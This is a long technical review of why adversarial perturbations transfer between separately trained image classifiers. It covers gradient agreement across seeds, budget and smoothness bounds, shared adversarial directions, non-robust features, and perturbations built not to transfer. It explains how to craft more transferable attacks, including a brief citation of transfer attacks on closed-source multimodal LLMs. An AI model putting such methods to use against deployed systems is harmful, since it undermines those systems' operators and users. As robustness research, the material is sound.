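The input gradients of deeper networks agree less. In the FashionMNIST experiment every added layer lowered the SNR, and the 101-layer ResNet in the table has a lower ratio than the 18-layer one on both datasets. The largest drop came from the non-linear operations, which were ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in a small area). The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier has no separate valleys, so runs with different seeds all move toward the same solution. This fits the very high transfer rates that Papernot and colleagues found between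 logistic regression models.

Wang, Siskind and Wang compared convolutional networks with one to five layers of equal width and found that networks of similar depth agreed more than networks of different depth. Depth therefore probably changes the mean direction somewhat, since this difference would not appear if the mean direction were exactly the same at every depth. However, their larger experiment found that the shallow and deep versions of each architecture were closely aligned.

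Both groups also tested how much of the noise comes from the initial weights. When Woerl and colleagues gave a set of ResNet18s the same initial weights and varied only the other sources of training randomness, the SNR rose from 0.694 to 0.830. By the formula above, the cosine rises from 0.33 to 0.41. Wang, Siskind and Wang measured the cosines directly and found that they rose from 0.075 with different initial weights to between 0.086 and 0.088 with the same ones. Keeping the order of the training batches the same while changing the initial weights gave a cosine of 0.076, which is no visible difference.

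If all networks start from the same weights, the average effect of those weights on the gradient becomes part of what the networks share. The rise in the cosine is therefore the fraction of a gradient's squared length that comes from this average effect, about 8% in one study and 1% in the other. Most of the model-specific component depends on the particular combination of initial weights and later randomness, so changing either one produces a largely new component. Earlier work on test accuracy and loss found much the same thing.

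### What the model-specific component consists of

Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, give a theoretical reason to expect such noise. Suppose all the training inputs lie in a flat subspace, leaving ℓ directions in which the data never vary. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the weights in those ℓ directions keep their random initial values. The input gradient is therefore also random in those directions. For two fully connected two-layer networks with different initial weights, they prove that the cosine between the parts of the gradients outside the data subspace is, with high probability, at most on the order of 1/√ℓ, which is the level expected by chance.

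According to *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), when two-layer ReLU networks are trained on data that lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, the part of the gradient outside that subspace is large, and adversarial perturbations exist in that direction. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large weights reduces this part of the gradient. Real data can also lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Melamed and Caruana represented each review in a set of film reviews with 32,000 numbers, and about 6,000 directions held all of the variation.

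However, the evidence about initial weights counts against the theorem as an explanation of the noise in image classifiers. If frozen initial values made up most of the model-specific component, two networks with the same initial weights should agree closely, but they agree only slightly more than networks with different initial weights. This is probably because a convolutional filter in the first layer covers only a small patch of the image, often 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 values in all. Patches of photographs vary in all 27 dimensions, so training can change the filter in every direction.

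The initial weights matter more when there is very little data. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used input gradients to choose the most important features in biological measurements of corals. When only the seed changed, the chosen features overlapped no more than random choices would. They overlapped more when the initial weights stayed the same and the training samples changed, so the gradients mostly reflected the initial weights.

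*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) treats an input gradient as a mixture of a part common across models and a model-specific part, which it places mostly in the high frequencies, meaning fine variation from pixel to pixel. Measurements by Jiang and Chen are consistent with this. They compared the gradient at an image with the gradients at copies in which each pixel value had changed by at most 1/255. In three adversarially trained ImageNet models, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.98, and the gradients had little fine detail. In eight standard models, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.90. This may help explain why slightly robust networks are such good sources of transferable perturbations, but a gradient that is stable within one network could still differ from another network's.

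Fine detail doesn't account for all of the difference between networks' gradients. Woerl and colleagues found that the gradients of networks trained from different seeds also differ in their coarse features. When they combined SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, with another averaging method, the SNR still stayed between 0.47 and 0.88. Jiang and Chen averaged the gradient of a standard ResNet-50 over randomly resized copies of each image, which raised the cosine between the signs of its gradient and those of other networks' gradients by only about 0.005.

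Separately trained networks agree more about which regions of an image matter than about how individual pixels affect the output. For Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from a network's late layers, Woerl and colleagues measured ratios of 1.4 to 3.2 on Imagenette. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) trained ten copies of each of several architectures to judge whether images are authentic. It found an average correlation of about 0.85 between heat maps from LIME, a method that records how the output changes when parts of the image change. Two networks can thus both rely on a dog's head but disagree about which pixels should get brighter to raise the score for "dog", and attacks computed from gradients depend on those pixels.

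### Attacking with the mean direction

If most of a gradient is noise, an attacker should do better by averaging the gradients of many networks. By the formulas, at an SNR of 0.59, a single source network's gradient has an expected cosine of 0.26 with the target's gradient. The mean gradient of 100 source networks reaches about 0.50, and the exact shared direction would reach 0.51. Adding more source networks cannot raise the expected cosine above 0.51, because the rest of the target's gradient is specific to the target.

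Wang, Siskind and Wang attacked a target network by estimating the mean gradient direction from their networks of width 160 and taking one sign-gradient step of 0.05 along it. They then measured how much of the target's score for the class remained. The mean direction lowered the score much more than the gradient of a single network did, whether that network was as wide as the target or the widest they had trained. On TinyImagenet, the mean direction lowered the score, but some single-network attacks raised it.

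The experiment measured scores rather than the share of images misclassified, so its results are not transfer rates. Its single-network attacks worked better from large networks to small ones than from small to large, whereas an earlier study found that large networks were the worse sources. Gradient agreement cannot explain such one-sided patterns, but an attack's success also depends on the length of the target's gradient and the distance to the target's decision boundary.

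Single networks and ensembles whose gradients lay closer to the mean direction had lower test loss, and the relation was much the same for both. This suggests that the shared component carries much of what the networks have learned about the task, but widening a network or adding members to an ensemble can improve both alignment with the mean direction and test loss for separate reasons.

### Transformers and larger models

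Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks trained on small image datasets. Woerl and colleagues tested no transformers. Wang, Siskind and Wang trained 100 small vision transformers at each of four widths on CIFAR-10, and found that agreement also rose with width. But the transformers' gradients were much more scattered than those of the convolutional networks.

As of December 2026, there seem to be no published measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how closely the raw input gradients of large transformers agree across random seeds. An obvious reason is the cost of fully training the same model many times. Language models are also harder to compare because their gradients are taken with respect to learned word vectors, and two separately trained models have different vectors for the same word. The cosine between their gradients therefore has no direct meaning.

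The most recent figure comes from *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), which studied 50 small models of the fruit fly's visual system. The models all follow the wiring of the real brain and estimate motion from short films. The average cosine between their input gradients was 0.14, which corresponds to an SNR of about 0.40, slightly below the range that Woerl and colleagues found. Ordinary convolutional networks trained for the same task agreed less, though Dhawan compared only six of them, two at each of three sizes.

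These results are hard to extrapolate to the largest models. Those models are much wider than the networks tested, which should raise the agreement between seeds. But they are also deeper and learn harder tasks, both of which lowered agreement in these experiments.

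## When shared gradient directions make a perturbation transfer

The input gradients of separately trained networks often have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to 0.25, yet perturbations computed on one network can fool another on most images. This can happen because common size limits often allow a perturbation to grow by more than the factor needed to make up for the poor alignment between the two networks' gradients, as estimated by a first-order calculation.

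### The budget a transferred perturbation needs

A network's *margin* on an image, m(x), is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The network is right as long as the margin is positive. Let g be the gradient of the target's margin with respect to the image. For a small step of L2 length ε in a direction u of length 1,

m(x + εu) ≈ m(x) + ε g·u.

An attacker who has the target's weights steps directly against g, so the margin falls by ε‖g‖. It reaches zero at

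b = m(x) / ‖g‖,

the target's own minimum budget for that image. An attacker who has only a source model steps against the source's margin gradient instead. If the two gradients have a cosine of c, the target's margin falls by εc‖g‖ and reaches zero at

ε = b / c.

A cosine of 0.25 therefore requires 4 times the target's own minimum. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/55, so it needs about 55 times the minimum. Half of all random directions raise the margin. The table applies the rule to cosines from the previous section.

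| Direction of the step | Cosine with the target's gradient | Budget, in multiples of the target's own minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Mean gradient of 100 networks, at an SNR of 0.59 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Gradient of one other network, at an SNR of 0.59 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| Gradient of one other network, in the experiments of Wang, Siskind and Wang | 0.075 | 13 |
| A typical random direction | 0.018 | 55 |

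The same factor of 1/c applies to sign-gradient steps under an L-infinity limit if the entries of the two gradients are roughly normally distributed. But attacks usually follow the loss gradient, which points the same way as the margin gradient only when one wrong class has nearly all of the probability not assigned to the correct class. Cosines between loss gradients therefore only approximate c.

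### How weak agreement gives high transfer rates

In this linear picture, a perturbation transfers on every image where b is at most cε, so the transfer rate depends on how far the attacker's limit exceeds the target's own minimum. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measured the cosines and transfer rates for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The loss gradients of a ResNet18 and a VGG16 had an average cosine of 0.141, but PGD perturbations made on the ResNet18 fooled the VGG16 at rates of 42.3% under a limit of 4/255, 71.4% under 8/255 and 90.6% under 16/255.

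With a cosine of 0.141, the perturbation needs to be about 7 times the target's own minimum. The rule would produce these transfer rates if the VGG16's minimum were below about 0.6/255 on 42.3% of images, below 1.1/255 on 71.4% and below 2.3/255 on 90.6%. Minima this small are realistic for undefended networks. In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues (2021) directly attacked three conventional ensembles of CIFAR-10 networks under a limit of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), and each ensemble classified only about 2% of the images correctly. A limit of 8/255 is thus several times what a direct attack needs, so a perturbation that is poorly aligned with the target's gradient can still succeed.

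The same reasoning applies to the nearly orthogonal gradients that Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation in a random direction must be about 388 times as large as the smallest one that fools the target. If the perturbation's direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the target's gradient, it must be only 20 times as large.

The rule also helps explain why transfer can be much easier in one direction than the other, even though the cosine is the same both ways. Suppose network A has a minimum of 0.1 on some image, network B has a minimum of 0.5, and their cosine is 0.25. Perturbations from A need a length of 2.0 to fool B, while perturbations from B need only 0.4 to fool A.

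The size of a perturbation therefore matters as much as its direction when testing provenance. Suppose a distilled copy's gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with its teacher's, a reference model's gradient has a cosine of 0.25 with the teacher's, and both models have the same minimum perturbation length b. A perturbation computed on the teacher fools only the copy if its length is between 2b and 4b. Beyond 4b it fools both models, which is useful to an attacker but is no longer evidence of distillation.

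### What the linear picture leaves out

The rule treats the target's gradient as constant over the step. It becomes exact if we use the target's average gradient along the straight line from the original image to the perturbed one. The relevant cosine is then between the perturbation and this average gradient, and it can differ a good deal from the cosine at the starting point. Jiang and Chen found that in standard ImageNet networks, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 is enough to noticeably change the gradient's direction.

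A worst-case calculation shows how curvature and a low cosine interact. Suppose that the target's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Curvature can then cancel at most βε²/2 of the fall in the margin, so the guaranteed fall is

εc‖g‖ − βε²/2.

This is largest at ε = c‖g‖/β. Beyond that length, a longer step weakens the guarantee. The margin is certain to reach zero for some step only if

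c² ≥ 2βb / ‖g‖.

The quantity βb/‖g‖ is the largest fraction by which the gradient can change over the distance b. The guarantee requires this fraction to be at most 1/2 when the cosine is 1, and at most 1/32, or about 3%, when the cosine is 0.25. Attackers therefore cannot always make up for poor alignment with a larger step. In practice, the curvature is seldom the worst case for the attacker, and transfer often succeeds even when the guarantee does not hold.

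### Gradient size, alignment and variability

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) derived the linear relation for two-class problems and based three measures on it. One is the size of the target's input gradient, which limits the damage any small perturbation can do. Another is the cosine between the source's and the target's gradients. Under an L2 limit and the linear approximation, this cosine equals the effect of a transferred perturbation divided by the effect of a direct attack of the same length.

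Their remaining measure belongs to the source and has no counterpart in the linear rule. It is the variance of the source's loss at the original, unperturbed image when one retrains the source on fresh samples of data:

V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²,

where ℓ is the loss and the average runs over training sets. If the loss surface changes greatly from one sample to the next, an attack may climb a peak that exists only in the one network the attacker happened to train. This is another way to measure how model-specific a source is. Like the cosine, it describes the situation at the original image, but an attacker can estimate it without access to the target.

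Demontis and colleagues tested the measures on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained targets on 5,900 digits and sources on a separate 5,900, and repeated this on ten splits of the data. The methods included support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version (regularisation penalises complicated solutions). Within each method open to gradient-based attacks, the strongly regularised target had smaller input gradients and resisted direct attacks better. Strongly regularised sources also produced more transferable perturbations on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the source data. Pairs of models with a higher cosine tended to have a higher ratio of transferred to direct damage, as the linear relation implies.

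Gradient sizes can be meaningfully compared only between models trained with the same learning method. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients in the experiment but was not the easiest to fool, because how easily a model is fooled also depends on its margin, which the quantity b includes. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes both its gradients and its margins ten times larger, so the smallest perturbation that changes the answer stays the same.

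Perturbations can transfer even to a target without a useful gradient. Small perturbations crafted on most other models fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees. In one tree, a node tested whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so it crosses many such thresholds by accident. When Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment on Android malware, with attacks that could add only a few features to a program, the forests were much harder to fool.

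### Bounds that combine similarity and smoothness

Yang and colleagues turned these ideas into formal guarantees. They assume that both models are β-smooth, meaning that the loss gradient changes by at most β times the distance between any two inputs. For targeted attacks, their lower bound on transfer depends on the smallest cosine over all inputs and labels, s, and their upper bound depends on the largest, s̄.

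The lower bound is easiest to read when the attack always succeeds on the source and neither model errs on clean inputs. It then reduces to

transfer rate ≥ (a − t − ε√(2 − 2s)) / (ε − t).

Here a is how far the source's loss for the chosen class falls under the attack, and t is how far the target's loss would have to fall for its answer to become that class. Dividing each by the length of the corresponding model's gradient turns it into a distance. The bound uses the least favourable input in both cases and allows for curvature, which shrinks a and enlarges t. The guarantee is therefore stronger for smoother models.

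A step of length ε cannot make a larger than ε, and t is positive in any realistic case. Even under the best conditions, then, the guaranteed transfer rate is at most

1 − √(2 − 2s).

This bound is 55% when the smallest cosine is 0.9 and zero when it is 0.5. Average cosines between separately trained image networks are mostly well below 0.5, and the smallest cosine over all inputs must be even lower. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for such networks, although perturbations often transfer between them.

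The upper bound is

transfer rate ≤ (L₁ + L₂) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + s̄)/2)) − βε²),

where L₁ and L₂ are the two models' average losses on clean data, B is the greatest length of any loss gradient, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model has for the chosen class on any clean input. It holds only when the denominator is positive. A single input that one of the models already places confidently in the chosen class can be enough to break that condition.

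The square root in the denominator, √((1 + s̄)/2), is the cosine between either gradient and the direction halfway between them, where s̄ is the cosine between the two gradients. For orthogonal gradients it is 0.71, so in the linear picture a step in that direction can fool both models if it is 1.41 times as long as the minimum needed to fool either one. The upper bound has to allow for this step because it covers every attack that works on the source, including one designed against both models. The factor in parentheses therefore falls only from 2 for identical gradients to 1.71 for orthogonal ones. In the linear picture, a simple step along the source's gradient doesn't transfer when the gradients are orthogonal, but another perturbation can still fool both models.

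Strictly speaking, neither bound applies to ordinary ReLU networks, whose gradients jump where one linear piece meets the next. The bounds are more useful as a reason to consider similarity and smoothness together than as predictions of transfer rates.

Yang and colleagues tested that argument by training ensembles whose members were meant to share few weaknesses. Their method penalises the absolute cosine between the members' gradients, and also penalises large gradients anywhere near the training images. Under direct PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.01, the resulting CIFAR-10 ensemble classified 50.5% of images correctly, while an ensemble trained with the cosine penalty alone classified none correctly. These results are only indirect evidence about transfer. But Yang and colleagues also measured transfer between the members of each ensemble, and it remained high under an earlier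 method that penalised cosines but not large gradients near the images. Networks can evidently have unrelated gradients at an image and still share a weakness a short distance away.

### Why slightly robust sources transfer well

Springer and colleagues found that slight adversarial training of a source network made its perturbations much better at fooling other networks, while stronger training brought further gains only on transformers. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient agreement. They measure smoothness by the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image.

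Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point within a distance ε of each training image. Near an image where the loss is at a local minimum, the first-order term vanishes, and the extra loss at the worst point is about

½ σ ε²,

where σ is that largest eigenvalue. Adversarial training therefore penalises curvature, with a weight that grows as the square of the training budget. When Zhang and colleagues varied the budget, curvature dropped sharply at small values and then levelled off. The cosine with standard targets fell gradually throughout. Slight robustness thus gives most of the gain in smoothness for a small loss of alignment, whereas a large budget continues to cost alignment after the gain has run out.

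Their comparison of training methods partly separates the two effects. The table shows attacks on a standard VGG16 from ResNet18 sources trained in different ways. The middle column is 1 divided by the cosine. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that favours weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

| Training of the source | Cosine with VGG16 | Budget multiple by the linear rule | Transfer at 4/255 | Transfer at 8/255 |
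|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 7.1 | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Adversarial training | 0.139 | 7.2 | 50.3% | 82.7% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 0.139 | 7.2 | 55.6% | 93.2% |
| Penalty on the Jacobian | 0.185 | 5.4 | 65.8% | 91.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 5.1 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
| SAM and a penalty on the Jacobian | 0.219 | 4.6 | 70.1% | 96.6% |

Penalising the loss gradient raised transfer at 8/255 from 71.4% to 93.2% but left the cosine almost unchanged, so the cosine at the starting image cannot explain the gain. A likely reason is that PGD on a rough source picks up new model-specific detail at every step, while the gradient of a smooth source stays in much the same direction. Smoothness would then improve the alignment of the whole perturbation but not of the first gradient.

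Gradient direction matters more when the perturbation limit is small. The source with the loss-gradient penalty did worse than the standard source against a DenseNet121 at 4/255 (63.7% versus 70.7%), but better at 8/255 (96.9% versus 93.0%). Zhang and colleagues' correlations across all their CIFAR-10 sources follow the same pattern. For attacks on a ResNet50, the correlation of cosine similarity with transfer fell from 0.91 at 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while that of smoothness with transfer rose from 0.54 to 0.75. The shift was less regular on ImageNette.

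Making a source network smoother does not improve transfer either if its gradients become less aligned with the target's. Label smoothing, which trains a network to give the wrong classes a little probability, made the sources smoother but reduced the cosine between their gradients and VGG16's by about two thirds. Transfer at 8/255 fell from 71.4% to around 45%. CutMix, which trains a network on images patched together from two others, reduced the cosine from 0.141 to 0.036, and transfer at 8/255 fell to between 15.7% and 37.6%, depending on how often CutMix was applied.

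Together, cosine and smoothness accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation in transfer rates between sources on CIFAR-10, and 69% to 85% on ImageNette. These good fits do not prove that the two quantities cause the differences, because each training method also changes other properties of a network. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of alignment to a change in the training data, since adversarial training and the augmentations all replace ordinary examples with altered ones. This explanation fits their results but is still a hypothesis.

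### How many directions two models share

A perturbation can work without following the gradient exactly. If the attacker's limit is n times a model's own minimum, any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least 1/n will work. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues asked how many mutually perpendicular directions meet such a condition in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). The squared cosines between a gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most n² directions can qualify. A suitable rotation achieves this maximum if the space has at least n² dimensions. At 4 times the minimum, for example, a linear model has 16 perpendicular adversarial directions.

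Tramèr and colleagues constructed these directions for a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, under an L2 limit of 5, and counted those that changed its answer. They found an average of 44 per image, about 25 of which also fooled a second, deeper network. Random perturbations of length 5 from the region the directions span fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%.

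The figure of 25 shared directions does not hold for all neural networks. For a pair of convolutional networks, the same method found 15 directions on the source, of which only about 2 transferred. The count also depends on the limit on perturbation length, because under a linear approximation, doubling the limit allows four times as many directions. An L2 length of 5 on a 784-pixel digit is a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel, which is easy to see. Generous limits therefore partly explain large numbers of shared directions, as they do high transfer rates.

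Tramèr and colleagues also directly compared the decision boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, on MNIST and on Android malware. They moved in a straight line from a test input until a model's answer changed, and recorded the distance. They did this in three directions: towards the nearest test input of another class, towards an adversarial example, and towards a random input that the model puts in another class. The gap between two models' boundaries is the difference between their distances along the same line.

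For most pairs, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the boundary, even in directions unrelated to an attack. In the adversarial direction, the average distance to the boundary of one undefended MNIST network was 1.64, and the average gap between its boundary and that of another undefended network was 0.32. A perturbation about 20% longer than the source's minimum would typically cross both boundaries. The main exception was the support vector machine as a source, because its adversarial directions gave much larger gaps.

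When the second network had been adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. The total of 2.27 was still less than half the limit of 5, so perturbations continued to transfer. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such defences left the boundary roughly where it was and mainly made the network's own gradients less useful to an attacker. That finding applies to the adversarial training of the time. Perturbations from standard models rarely fool networks trained with later versions, which use PGD perturbations.

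### When accurate models must share a direction

Some perturbations work on many models without being computed from any source model. Tramèr and colleagues computed the average image of each of two classes, then shifted every test image in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. On handwritten 3s and 7s, a shift of L2 length 4 reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The digits remained easy for a person to recognise. Anyone with labelled data can compute this perturbation, so a model's weakness to it cannot show that the model had a particular teacher.

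They also proved a condition under which the shift has to work. It treats a network as a fixed set of features φ(x) followed by a linear classifier with weights w. Let Δ be the cosine between w and the difference of the two class averages in feature space. It must be positive and much larger than the classifier's error rate. The shift in the image must also carry over to the features, so that they move mostly along the line between their own class averages. In units of half the distance between those averages, the condition is

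average movement along the line ≥ 1 + (√(1 − Δ²) / Δ) × average movement sideways.

The classifier then misclassifies at least some shifted images. The published version has 1 − Δ in place of the square root, which makes the condition too easy to satisfy. The correction makes no difference for the linear model, because its features do not move sideways. It could matter for the quadratic model and the fully connected network, which the paper lists as meeting the condition. The convolutional network did not meet even the easier condition and still misclassified 24% of the shifted images, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

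Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, add a case in which two models learn from different samples. They begin with linear classifiers that all separate the same training set perfectly. One of these, the maximum-margin classifier, keeps the greatest distance from the nearest examples. Its weight vector has the form

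w* = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢ, with aᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ = 0,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 for the two classes. Any other separating classifier, with weights w and offset k, has yᵢ(w·xᵢ + k) > 0 on every example. Multiplying by aᵢ and adding up gives w·w* > 0, since the offset cancels. A long enough step along w*, in the direction that suits the example's class, therefore changes the answer of every separating classifier.

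This result extends to two linear classifiers trained on independent samples of n examples. If both classify most of their own examples correctly and with some confidence, and their weights are not too large, a single direction very probably works against both on a large share of the two samples. A similar result holds for two-layer ReLU networks that fit the same data, as long as the output weights are not negative.

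These theorems put no limit on the length of the step. Moving an image far enough towards the other class will make it a real member of that class, so the theorems have little bearing on perturbations that people cannot see. They also don't show that an attacker who follows one model's gradient will find the shared direction. Charles and colleagues draw two accurate linear classifiers for which a step against either one's weights never changes the other's prediction. Both weight vectors can still be at an angle of less than 90 degrees to w*. The upper bound of Yang and colleagues involves the same geometry, in which the models share a weakness that neither gradient points to.

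Accurate models do not always share a weakness, however. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering their images of 3s and 7s. Before the change, a linear and a quadratic model both had over 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of perturbations transferred between them. The researchers then gave two central pixels in each image new values, with opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7.

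The product of the two pixels now predicts the class perfectly, but neither pixel alone helps predict it. A linear model cannot use the product, so it still relies on the shape of the digit. The quadratic model relies on the product, so flipping the sign of one of the two pixels, which reverses the product's sign, fools it. Both models are accurate and easy to fool, but because they depend on different features, the perturbation that fools one has no effect on the other. An attacker has to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

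## Useful features and model-specific errors as explanations of transfer

The two-pixel experiment suggests that a perturbation transfers between models when they rely on the features it changes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended this idea to deep networks and real photographs. They argue that images contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns as readily as it uses ears or tails. Because the patterns are in the data, separately trained networks tend to learn similar ones, even from different samples. An attack on one network reverses these patterns and so misleads the others too.

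Perturbations might instead exploit errors specific to one trained network, such as the effects of overfitting, in which case there would be little reason to expect them to transfer. Nakkiran (2019) constructed such perturbations in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Since perturbations that exploit useful features also exist, the dispute is mostly about which kind an attack finds.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

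Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if it is correlated with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

It is *γ-robustly useful* if a correlation of at least γ remains after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for every image:

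E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful feature is non-robust if this condition fails for every γ ≥ 0, which means an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong class on average.

For a linear feature, the left-hand side of the second condition has a simple form, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives as

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖a‖* / s.

Here a is the vector of weights and s is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. ‖a‖* is the sum of the absolute values of the weights under an L-infinity limit of ε, and the Euclidean length of a under an L2 limit.

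Suppose, for example, that an image has 10,000 pixels. Each pixel is on average 0.01 above its usual value in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. A single pixel has a correlation of only 0.1 with the label, but the sum of all the pixels has a correlation of 0.995, so a classifier based on the sum would make almost no errors. If an attacker moves each pixel by 0.02 toward the other class's average, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the sum's correlation with the label becomes about −1. The perturbed images now have the average pixel values of the other class, so every model that relies on the sum makes the same mistake.

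### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the perturbation links each image to its label. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and chose a target class t for each training image. They then perturbed the image towards t with 100 PGD steps, under an L2 limit of 0.5 (a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 on the 0-to-255 scale), and replaced its true label with t. They trained a network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on clean images with their true labels.

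In one version, the *random-label set*, t was a random class, so what a person sees in a picture has almost no relation to its label. In the other, the *shifted-label set*, t was always the next class in the list, so every dog had the label "frog", and only the perturbations linked that label to real frogs. A network that learned from the visible shapes in this set would call test dogs frogs and get nearly everything wrong.

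The table shows the new networks' accuracy on clean test images. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, with a larger limit on perturbation size.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

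Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so perturbations towards "frog" must contain something that also helps to recognise real frogs. The network trained on the shifted-label set gave 43.7% of test images their true label and only 16.2% the shifted label, so it relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content. The two CIFAR-10 results held up fairly well on a newer set of test photographs, at 55% and 44%.

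As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training sets with perturbations from an adversarially trained network. Perturbations this small seldom change that network's predictions, so they should contain few strongly predictive patterns. A network trained on the new shifted-label set gave only 5.8% of test images their true label and gave 65.5% the shifted label, so it had learned from the visible content, as the explanation implies.

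A linear model shows how learning from perturbations can work. The gradient of its score is its weight vector w, so each perturbation adds a small multiple of w, with the sign of the assigned label. If the labels are random and there are enough images, the images themselves average out and only w remains correlated with the labels. A new linear model therefore learns roughly the old model's weights. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) extended this analysis to a network with one hidden layer in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for wide two-layer networks and any data distribution, perturbations contain enough class-specific information to learn from.

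### Learning from perturbations and being fooled by them

The mislabelled training sets show that perturbations contain useful patterns, but not that these patterns make them transfer. To test the link, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five architectures on the shifted-label set from their ResNet-50, and measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. The perturbations more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the set, even when the researchers counted only targeted transfer.

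This is the most direct evidence that useful features explain transfer, but it isn't strong. Ilyas and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, and one based on five architectures would be very imprecise. An architecture might also learn more from the ResNet-50's perturbations, and be easier to fool with them, because it resembles the ResNet-50 in some other way. That resemblance could be in how the networks represent features internally, where *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) looks for the cause of adversarial examples.

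### Leakage from robust features

The accuracy of 63.3% on the random-label set overstates how much a network can learn from non-robust features, because the attack can also make robust features predictive of the assigned labels. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by only 0.1. The feature is robust because the attack cannot reverse its sign. With random labels, the feature is uncorrelated with the assigned label at first. But the attack moves it by 0.1 towards the assigned label in every image, and a network can learn from the resulting correlation of 0.1.

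Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with the ten features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness can be checked exactly. Using only these features, a linear classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-label set and 6.8%, below chance, after training on the shifted-label set. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but this appears to be the ImageNet figure, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. The 23.5% is a lower bound because non-linear robust features could leak more.

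The control with the adversarially trained network gave a similar result. A new network trained on that network's perturbations reached 25.2% accuracy in the random-label version, but only 5.8% in the shifted-label version.

Leakage cannot help a network trained on the shifted-label set. In the cat-and-dog example, the feature's value for a cat labelled "dog" falls from 1 to 0.9, which still indicates a cat, so a network that uses the feature learns the wrong label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that this was one of the main reasons for building the set. The lower figure of 43.7% is therefore the better evidence for useful non-robust features.

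### Perturbations built not to transfer

Nakkiran's attack looks for a perturbation that fools one network f and leaves other networks' answers alone. He trained ten more ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 from new random initialisations, f₁ to f₁₀, and replaced the usual PGD step with

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α( ∇ₓL(f, xₖ, t) + meanᵢ ∇ₓL(fᵢ, xₖ, y) ) ),

where k counts the steps, t is the target class and y the true class. The first gradient moves the image towards class t for the attacked network. The second keeps the other ten networks confident in the true class. In practice, he used the sign of the combined gradient under an L-infinity limit, and scaled it to a fixed length under an L2 limit.

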